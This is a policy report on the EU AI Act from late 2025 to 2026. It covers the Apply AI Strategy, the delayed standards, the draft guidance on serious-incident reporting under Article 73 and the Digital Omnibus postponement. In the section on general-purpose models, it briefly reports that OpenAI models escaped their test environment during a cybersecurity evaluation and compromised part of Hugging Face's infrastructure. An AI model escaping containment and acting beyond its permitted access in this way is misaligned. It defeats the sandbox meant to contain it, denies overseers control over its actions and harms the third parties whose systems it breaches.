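# The EU AI Act from October to December 2025: the Apply AI Strategy, the draft guidance on serious incidents and the Digital Omnibus

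## The AI Act and its timetable in autumn 2025

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In October 2025 the most demanding ones, the requirements for high-risk AI systems, were still at least ten months away. In the last quarter of 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, took three steps related to the Act. It published the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get companies and public bodies to use more AI; consulted on draft guidance about reporting serious incidents; and, on 19 November, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law to postpone the high-risk rules and loosen some others. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted an altered version of the proposal on 8 July 2026, according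 to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the timetable of autumn 2025 is no longer in force.

### Categories, roles and authorities

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices, such as social scoring, which is rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in an unrelated part of life. High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. An Annex III system is high-risk because of its use. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) gives the examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. An Annex I system is high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must check before sale under EU product safety law, as is the case for many medical devices. For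 chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mostly requires that people know they are talking to a machine or looking at a synthetic image. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces almost no duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

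A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a software company sells a CV-screening tool to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider has most of the obligations. It must manage risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It also decides whether a system in an Annex III area is high-risk at all, since the Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task. Under the original text, the provider still had to register such an exempt system in an EU database. After the sale, it must report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions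 and put competent people in charge of oversight. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

The Commission and the member states share enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems and receive the incident reports. Each member state also needs a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess certain systems.

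Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and a number of them, including Germany, missed the date. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's consultations found delays in designating both authorities and assessment bodies, but it does not list the countries. On 3 December 2025, *AI Act* (2025), by the law firm CMS, still described German market surveillance as something the country would set up. The draft German law, summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *Germany's Implementation Act for the EU AI Act*, gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency and puts the financial regulator BaFin in charge of high-risk AI in regulated financial activities. Providers in Germany thus had a compliance date, but German law had not yet formally designated the authority that would supervise them.

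The timetable below is as of 1 October 2025. The February 2025 entry is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the August 2026 date for high-risk rules comes from Niestadt, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz confirms that the process ends in August 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; the duty to ensure AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the AI they work with |
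| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Requirements for Annex III systems; openness duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for Annex I systems |

The dispute of that autumn concerned the last two rows.

### Why the standards were late

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the text gives no figure or test. Technical standards supply that detail. Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes a harmonised standard as a voluntary specification from one of the recognised European standards bodies. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI Act's standards, which their joint committee JTC 21 drafts at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes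 a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard may presume that its system meets the legal requirement the standard covers.

The law applies with or without standards, but without them a provider has to work out alone what counts as adequate risk management or data, and it bears the risk that an authority will later disagree. Standards matter even more for some biometric systems, because the provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment.

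The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. These dates come from slides that JTC 21 presented to national delegations in September 2025, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Press reports put the original deadline in August 2025. By April 2025, the standards bodies expected to need until 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The Commission then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the first high-risk rules were to apply.

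JTC 21 told the delegations that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus among participants from more than 20 countries took time, and that many of its experts were new to drafting standards. It expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. On that schedule, some would probably arrive after the rules they were supposed to explain had begun to apply.

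The draft standards were at different stages. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the working group on quality management agreed its text unanimously on 14 October and sent it to public enquiry, where anyone in a member country could comment until 22 January 2026. The cybersecurity draft was almost as far along. The group on risk management was still working through objections to its text. The standards on datasets and on bias had no working drafts yet, and the committee tentatively expected those in December.

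CEN and CENELEC responded with unusual measures. On 30 September their technical board stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the board decided that a standard could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual second, formal vote. It also decided that a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. The aim is to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

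MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several of the key people in the work opposed the move. Their worry is understandable, because a standard gets its authority from the consensus behind it, and here a few people would settle the text of the hardest drafts. CEN-CENELEC answered, correctly, that every draft would still pass through the working groups and the public enquiry. But it conceded in the same statement that where the formal vote is dropped, comments from the enquiry go into the next version of the standard, not the one about to be published. The chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan to take account of the concerns.

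The target date for the standards, the fourth quarter of 2026, begins two months after the Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the acceleration could shorten the gap between the rules and their standards but would not close it. Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that a spokesperson had already mentioned "alternative solutions" in April. By autumn the discussion had moved to changing the date the rules would apply.

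### The argument over delay

Risto Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* (2025) is a running record of this argument, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Six issues cover the last quarter of 2025, from number 87 on 1 October to number 92 on 15 December.

Calls to delay the Act drew much of their authority from a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued that heavy regulation holds EU companies back against competitors elsewhere. In June 2025 dozens of start-ups and investors, including Synthesia and Lovable, asked the EU to pause the Act's rollout, according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. In July the heads of more than 40 companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop", according to Euronews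 (2025). heise online's *AI Regulation* reports that in June the Czech Republic proposed postponing some parts of the Act by two years, and that Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late.

The Commission refused in early July, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. By August, however, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, had indicated that a decision on a pause would come by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*.

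Civil society groups evidently did not trust the refusal either. On 9 July 43 associations, among them the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners to oppose delaying or reopening the Act. Stieffatre gives their reasons in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and they thought that even small amendments could roll back fundamental rights and undermine legal certainty. The advocates of delay also appealed to certainty, but they attributed the uncertainty to rules without standards, while the associations attributed it to reopening a law a year after passing it, which would disadvantage anyone who had already prepared.

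On 16 September the Commission opened a call for evidence on its planned digital omnibus. *EU AI Act on the List of the European Commission's Digital Simplification* (2025), by the law firm Akin, noted that the possible measures included "targeted adjustments" to the AI Act. The same day Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said that the Act's first rules had caused no major complications, but that the high-risk stage should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He wanted enforcement to rely more on judging AI after the fact, by how it performs in the real world. He gave no end date for the pause. Before the high-risk rules apply, their drawbacks can probably only be estimated, which the legislature had already tried to do.

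The call closed on 14 October. Niestadt writes that most respondents supported simplification, but they disagreed about what it should involve. Several business representatives asked for a new high-risk timeline, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. Smaller companies asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a submission on behalf of start-ups, complained of duplicate paperwork and of enforcement that differs between countries. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews with companies, similarly found that the AI Act itself was not the main obstacle and that firms struggled most where it overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery. A later start date would delay the problems caused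 by this overlap without resolving them.

On 23 October the European Council (2025), in which the heads of state and government meet, called on the Commission to bring forward further simplification packages "swiftly", and named digital rules among the areas. Its conclusions mention neither the AI Act nor a postponement of it. They do welcome "stop-the-clock" measures that the EU had taken on sustainability reporting, batteries and chemicals, so the leaders had at least approved of delaying rules in other areas.

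On 29 October, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* that the ministry wanted the high-risk rules delayed by one year. In the paper it sent to Brussels, the German government requested the delay for both Annex I and Annex III. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, Berlin also wanted to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment, widen the exemption for research, and extend to all small and medium-sized companies a concession that the Act gave only to the very smallest. Late standards can justify a year's delay, but they don't justify dropping the rights assessment, because it is a duty of deployers and does not depend on a technical standard.

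France publicly joined Germany in supporting a twelve-month delay at the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission's proposal. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced there that both governments backed it (Brandstätter, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*, 2025). According to Armangau and Genovese, she argued that the Act created too many uncertainties and that Europe could not risk slowing its companies while the United States and China led the race. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, went further and questioned the law's design, preferring to let companies build products first and examine their safety afterwards. President Macron similarly said, "We have to innovate before regulating" (AFP, *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*, 2025).

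Spain and the Netherlands disagreed, arguing that a delay would weaken the safeguards before they could operate, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Members of the European Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that reopening the law would mainly benefit large American technology companies, which in their view had been stalling on compliance. By then a leaked draft of the proposal was circulating, with December 2027 as the expected date for Annex III systems, four months later than under the one-year delay France and Germany wanted.

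## The Apply AI Strategy of 8 October 2025

On 8 October 2025, while governments and companies were still arguing over a delay to the high-risk rules, the European Commission published the *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a plan to get more AI into use. The strategy, numbered COM(2025) 723, is a communication, a document in which the Commission tells Parliament and the Council what it intends to do. It is not a law, so companies and national authorities have no duty to follow it, and its promises bind the Commission only politically. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the Commission chose to promote deployment rather than propose further AI legislation.

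The strategy starts from the low use of AI by EU businesses. In 2024 only 13.5% of them used it, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat had not yet published its 2025 figure of about 20% of businesses. The Commission gives several reasons for the low use, few of which have much to do with the AI Act. Many small firms fear that AI is too complicated or too expensive, and most products on the market are aimed at larger companies. Hospitals lack good data, and their staff often lack the training to use AI or the confidence to rely on it. Farmers worry about liability and about losing control over decisions.

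Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said at the launch that the firms that did use AI mostly used it for office work, and the Commission wanted to bring it into industry. The EU's existing target is for three-quarters of firms to use AI by 2030 (Kroet, 2025, *European Commission eyes ramping up AI to keep up with US*).

### The measures

The Commission's main advice, which it calls an "AI first policy", is that a company or public body with a problem to solve should consider early on whether AI could help. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen asked organisations to "always first consider AI solutions when making strategic decisions" and said this requires weighing the opportunities and the risks. An organisation that considers AI and decides against it has therefore still followed the advice.

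The Commission also wants organisations to choose European suppliers. In the communication, it encourages them to build on "European solutions" and expects public bodies to create demand for European open-source AI. Virkkunen spoke more bluntly of a "buy European AI" approach, especially for the public sector. The Commission wants this because it thinks other states could use dependence on foreign technology as a weapon. The preference is also advice, since the communication sets no quota and changes no procurement rule.

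Most of the document consists of projects for ten industries and the public sector. The industries are healthcare, robotics, manufacturing and construction, defence and space, transport, telecommunications, energy, climate and environment, food and farming, and culture and media. Two of the projects show what the Commission had in mind:

- **Screening centres.** A European network of centres would use AI to detect cancer and cardiovascular disease earlier, including in areas with few specialists. The centres would also test the tools. A diagnostic model that works well on its developer's data can do worse on patients elsewhere, so the centres would measure how it performs locally, in ordinary clinical practice. For this they would draw on the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health data, and on EU collections of cancer images and genomes.
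- **Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities.** In selected cities, European companies would run self-driving vehicles as a working service, for example to take commuters from door to door. The Commission writes that overlapping national and EU rules make such vehicles hard to test and approve. The project would therefore use two options in the AI Act: regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under an authority's supervision, and testing in real-world conditions.

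In the strategy's annexes, the European Commission set a target date for each project. The screening network is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the cities initiative in the last quarter of 2026.

The main measure for small firms concerns the European Digital Innovation Hubs, more than 250 local centres in over 85% of EU regions that help companies with digital technology. The Commission has turned them into "Experience Centres for AI", where firms can try out AI tools, get training and apply for access to EU computing facilities. It also planned to invite European companies to offer their models and systems to the hubs, which would then promote them. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own point that small firms need impartial advice. If the best tool for a firm comes from outside Europe, the hub has to choose between advising the firm well and promoting European products.

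The strategy also supports frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Commission planned a Frontier AI Initiative for the first quarter of 2026, which would bring companies and research laboratories together and hold EU-wide competitions to develop open models. Selected projects would get free time on the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe could use the results. A companion strategy on AI in science, adopted the same day, launched a pilot called RAISE to pool money, computing power, data and researchers, with plans to double the EU research programme's yearly AI investment to over €3 billion, according to the European Commission (2025).

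### The money

The Commission said it was "mobilising" around €1 billion. The money comes from existing programmes, notably Horizon Europe for research, the Digital Europe Programme, EU4Health and Creative Europe. Kroet confirms that all of it was already in the EU's long-term budget.

The communication does not break the sum down by sector or year. An even split across the eleven sectors would give each about €90 million and leave nothing for the hubs, training or frontier models. The Commission expects the money to attract further investment but does not estimate how much. For comparison, according to Commission data cited by Kroet, venture capital investment in AI was close to €7 billion in the EU, €12.9 billion in China and €58.5 billion in the United States.

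### Who steers it, and how to tell whether it works

The Commission planned to turn the AI Alliance, an existing discussion forum, into the Apply AI Alliance. Companies, researchers, trade unions and civil society groups can join it, take part in work on a particular sector and tell officials what obstacles they face. The AI Office would host yearly meetings and set up boards to follow progress in each sector.

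National governments discuss the strategy in the AI Board, the body of member state representatives that the AI Act created. According to ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, the Commission presented the strategy there on 24 October 2025, and the governments also compared their difficulties in carrying out the Act.

An AI Observatory, due in the second quarter of 2026, would measure the effects of AI in each sector and on jobs. The Commission would then use its findings to propose a target for public and private investment in AI. It had already worked out with the OECD how to measure such investment, which makes sense as a first step because a target means little if every country counts differently. But the strategy gives no amount or date for the investment target and has no adoption target of its own, so it contains no figure by which to judge its success later.

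### Help with the AI Act

The Commission writes that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to carrying out the AI Act and were slowing the uptake of AI. In response, it launched two services on the day it published the strategy (The EU AI Act Newsletter, 20 October 2025).

The Single Information Platform is a website with answers to common questions, official guidance and material from the member states. Its Compliance Checker helps a company find out whether it has duties under the Act and what steps it must take. The AI Act Explorer helps users browse the law's chapters and annexes. At the AI Act Service Desk, experts working with the AI Office answer questions that companies submit through an online form. A software firm with a CV-screening tool, for instance, could use the checker to see whether it has obligations as a provider, then ask the desk about anything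 still unclear. The platform started in English, French and German. In *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), the European Commission promised to make it available in all 24 official languages in early 2026.

The law firm Reed Smith points out that Article 62 of the Act obliges the AI Office to run such a platform. Neither service could make up for the late standards.

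The Commission also promised two sets of guidelines. One would explain which systems count as high-risk and was due in the first quarter of 2026. The other, due from the third quarter of 2026, would explain how the Act applies alongside other EU laws, such as those on machinery and radio equipment. Companies had complained a good deal about that overlap, so it is odd that the Commission scheduled these guidelines later.

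### Reactions

The most detailed criticism came from Feyo Sickinghe in *The EU’s Apply AI Strategy* (2025), published by the law firm Bird & Bird. He welcomed the competitions for open frontier models as a good step towards European AI, but thought the Commission had concentrated on policy initiatives and centres of expertise when companies needed better conditions for investment. He wrote that small firms still struggled to find funding for AI despite the large existing EU programmes, and argued that Europe's aversion to risk, and the regulation that follows from it, seemed to scare off investors. He offered no data for this, and company interviews published that autumn had found that the AI Act itself was not the main obstacle.

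Sickinghe's complaint that the strategy sets no priorities is easier to check. The annexes list 70 actions, and the Commission labels 38 of them "flagships". Because that is more than half, a company or an official cannot use the label to work out what comes first. He also asked how anyone could keep track of all the other plans and programmes the document refers to. The software industry group BSA had the same difficulty, remarking in *EU* (2025) that the EU was not short of strategies but that it was unclear how they fit together.

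According to Open Future's *The European Commission presents the “Apply AI” Strategy* (2025), Virkkunen responded to concerns about "locked-in" partnerships with foreign suppliers by arguing that the EU should prioritise European open-source AI. A customer is locked in when it has built so much around one supplier's closed product that leaving becomes too costly. Open-source software lets the customer change supplier or run the system itself. Her answer is reasonable where a good European open-source product exists, but elsewhere the advice to put AI first could increase dependence on foreign suppliers, because the quickest way for a company to start using AI may be to buy an American product.

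Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said, "Putting AI first also means putting safety first", as eeNews Europe reported. The communication supports this only in part. It includes guidelines for checking medical AI after hospitals start using it, asks for safety to be part of the design of frontier models, mentions non-discrimination and promises to monitor the effect on jobs. But the chapter on trust is mostly about helping companies comply with the AI Act, and it adds no new protection for the people whom AI systems affect. A plan for adoption can leave that protection to the law, but the protection then depends on the law applying, and six weeks later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules.

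The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups, backed the strategy in January 2026. The EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) called for swift and concrete action, especially for smaller firms, and argued that Europe should make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths while others compete on speed and scale.

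### Results by the end of 2026

In April 2026 the Commission stated that it had already earmarked €1 billion in funding calls, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. This money is reserved for projects, but companies and hospitals may not have spent it yet. The Apply AI Alliance was running by the summer. The Commission was also preparing the promised AI strategy for the cultural sectors and took comments on it until 11 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes call for evidence on an AI strategy*.

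The guidelines on high-risk systems were due by the end of March, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft until 23 June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

On 17 November 2026 the European Commission marked the strategy's first anniversary with a summit in Brussels for nearly 1,000 people and a prize for three start-ups. The Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake* announced success stories but gave no figures on what the strategy had achieved.

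Less than two weeks later, von der Leyen received another plan, this one for industrial AI, with ten proposals for six sectors, all of which the 2025 strategy already covered in some form. Vyggo (2026), in *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*, reports that the plan was due in March 2027 but came early because AI was developing so fast. Its proposals set goals for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months, and one ambition is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. The plan is more selective than the Apply AI Strategy and includes at least one number against which progress can be measured. It also adds to the many documents that BSA and Sickinghe complained about.

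Meanwhile, more companies were using AI. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of Finnish enterprises used AI in spring 2026, 17 percentage points more than a year earlier. A Commission research centre also found a very rapid rise across European business, with large differences between sectors, as The Paper's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in October.

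A Eurobarometer survey that month found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management means digital systems that help to schedule or assess staff, and these do not always involve AI, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 13.5% of 2024. Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental.

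The strategy can explain little of this growth so far. Many of its projects were due only at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and the Finnish survey took place about half a year after the launch. Small firms, which the Commission most wanted to reach, were still behind. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that smaller companies lagged in every country she studied between 2021 and 2025. She also found that AI use was correlated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation, but this does not show whether AI made firms more productive or whether productive firms adopted it sooner.

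## The draft guidance on reporting serious incidents

The Commission was already consulting on draft guidance for reporting serious AI incidents when it published the Apply AI Strategy. The guidance covers how providers should report these incidents from August 2026, and the consultation ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act had required guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was almost eight weeks late.

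### The duty in Article 73

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
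- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

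| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning one that affects people in several member states | 2 days |

A provider that does not have all the facts in time may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

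Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring tool it built itself, which makes it both provider and deployer, and the tool rejects creditworthy people from certain districts. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, so the tool is high-risk. Suppose also that the Act's rules fully apply to it and that the bank learns of the problem on 1 March. If its analysts conclude on 5 March that the tool probably caused the rejections, the bank must report immediately. Even if they are still investigating, it must report by 16 March.

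The bank must then assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the tool during its investigation in any way that could hide the cause. In practice it should probably stop using the tool and keep a copy before retraining it. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission and, because this case concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect them.

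### How the Commission read the definition

The Act does not define "malfunction". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the word for cases where a system does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. The bank's wrong rejections are misclassifications, so they clearly count as malfunctions.

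A tool is harder to classify if its developers deliberately included the postcode because it helped to predict defaults. Such a tool works as designed, while the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Yet the draft's examples of serious incidents include a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. The example is the better guide, because otherwise a provider could avoid reporting discrimination that it had built into the tool.

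Under the Commission's draft, the causal link is established if the harm probably would not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. "Indirectly" covers cases in which a person acts on the system's output, such as a loan officer who refuses a loan because of a wrong score. But the harm must come from the system's intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the officer typed in the wrong income, the provider would probably have nothing to report.

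The Commission's most debatable reading of the Act is that breaches of fundamental rights obligations need to be reported only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's catalogue of fundamental rights). The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious, but it does not use that word for these breaches. The Commission argues that without this threshold, authorities would receive reports that require no action.

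The bank's case passes this test, since the European Commission's examples include credit scoring that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The rejection of a single applicant because of her address might not pass, although the draft elsewhere uses one denied loan to illustrate indirect causation. The test would spare authorities a lot of paperwork, but discrimination often first comes to light through isolated complaints, and the Commission describes the reporting duty as an early warning system. Guidance also cannot change the Act, so a court could still decide that smaller infringements are reportable.

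The draft guidance also sets high thresholds for the other harms. To qualify, property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price and normally has to make the property unusable for its purpose. An infrastructure disruption is irreversible if, for instance, the operator has to rebuild physical installations or permanently loses essential records. A power cut that engineers repair within hours would not count.

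### When the deadline shrinks to two days

The bank's deadline is shorter if the case is a widespread infringement. Under Article 3(61) of the Act, an infringement is widespread if it harms people's collective interests in at least two member states other than those where the conduct took place or where the responsible company is established. It is also widespread if the same operator engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time. The Commission adds that the event must be a serious incident.

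Suppose the bank uses the tool in Germany, Austria and Italy. On 1 March it knows only about the German rejections, but on 8 March it finds the same pattern in the other two countries. Its deadline for reporting is then probably 10 March instead of 16 March. Neither the Act nor the draft explicitly states that the two days run from the later discovery, but if they ran from 1 March, the deadline would have passed before the bank knew it applied.

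The draft leaves two other points unclear. Its examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, but not equal access to credit. The bank's case still seems to fit, because the Commission defines a collective interest as one that a group of people shares. The draft also does not explain when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. A bank might receive twenty complaints over several months before anyone sees a pattern, and it could argue that the reporting period started only then.

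### The deployer and the template

If the bank had bought the tool from a software company, the company would have to report the incident. The bank, as deployer, would have to inform the company immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the company did not answer within another 24 hours, the bank would take over the provider's obligations. That makes sense for the report, but the obligations also include investigating and correcting the system, and a customer may lack the access to do either.

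The draft came with a standard reporting form. According to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, its five parts cover administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's own analysis and further comments. A common form should help authorities in different countries notice when they are dealing with the same fault.

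### Overlap with other reporting duties

Banks already report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on IT security in finance. To avoid double reporting, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires providers of Annex III systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations if the providers are already subject to equivalent reporting rules. The Commission's draft guidance treats DORA's rules as equivalent.

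If the bank's tool crashes and stops all lending for a week, the bank reports the crash only under DORA. It must still report the discriminatory rejections under the AI Act, because they concern fundamental rights, even if it has already reported them to its financial supervisor as an IT problem.

Under the Act, the exemption depends on the provider. A software company that sells a scoring tool to banks is usually not a financial entity with its own duty to report under DORA, so it would still have to report every type of serious incident. The draft obscures this by calling AI systems, rather than companies, "financial entities".

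The draft is less consistent on critical infrastructure. The Commission first writes that an incident reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. It later writes that, because NIS2 already applies to sectors such as water and electricity, AI systems in those sectors fall under the AI Act's reporting duty only for breaches of fundamental rights. Read literally, the later passage would mean that the two-day deadline for infrastructure applies to few cases.

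Medical devices have a similar exemption in the Act itself. Providers of AI in these devices report only fundamental rights cases under Article 73 and report physical injuries under the medical device rules. Yet the draft's example of indirect harm is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to give a patient the wrong treatment. A provider could easily conclude that it has to report the injury under the AI Act.

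The Commission had evidently not decided how far Article 73 overlapped with other laws. Its questionnaire asked whether the reporting duties in DORA, NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the directive on the resilience of critical entities were "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to those in Article 73. It also invited respondents to describe incidents they would have to report under several laws at once.

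Exempting companies that already report under DORA seems right only in some cases. Companies reasonably want to file one report instead of several, especially in the first days after an incident. But a bank's scoring tool can cause harm without disrupting its IT, and DORA, which covers IT disruptions, may then require no report. If the harm is to property rather than fundamental rights, a blanket exemption could mean that no authority is told.

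Industry's main complaint was vagueness. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote in October that many terms in the definition of a serious incident were undefined or vague, and that companies had broadly criticised the confusion this caused when they tried to set up reporting procedures. The draft helps clarify several of these terms. Companies would still have struggled to build a procedure on it, because some passages were unfinished and the Commission put off explaining much of the overlap.

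### General-purpose models report separately

Article 73 does not cover general-purpose AI models. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission published a separate template for these providers. If someone built a credit-scoring tool on such a model, Article 73 would cover a fault in the tool, and Article 55 would cover a serious incident involving the model itself.

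The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has already received a prominent report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office and the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), which argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

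### Does Article 73 have any effect yet?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did so by changing the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the Omnibus left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty to report serious incidents has therefore formally applied since that day.

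For systems on the market, however, the reporting duty in Article 73 has no effect before the new dates. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. Although Annex III already lists credit scoring, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Any scoring tool in use today is such a system, so the bank does not have to report its faults under Article 73. The Omnibus also directly postponed the deployer's duty to give notice of serious incidents, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III.

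Testing under Article 60 may be an exception. That article, which has applied since August 2026, lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them, but companies must report serious incidents during the tests in accordance with Article 73. Article 111(2) does not exempt a system that is not yet on the market or in use, but it is unclear whether such a system can count as high-risk before Article 6 applies.

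Article 111(2) also applies after the new dates, so if the bank started using its tool in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, it will not have to report incidents in 2028 either. The European Union extended this exemption to units of the same unchanged model sold later. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, and they have until August 2030. Authorities may therefore receive few incident reports at first about the tools that have been in use longest.

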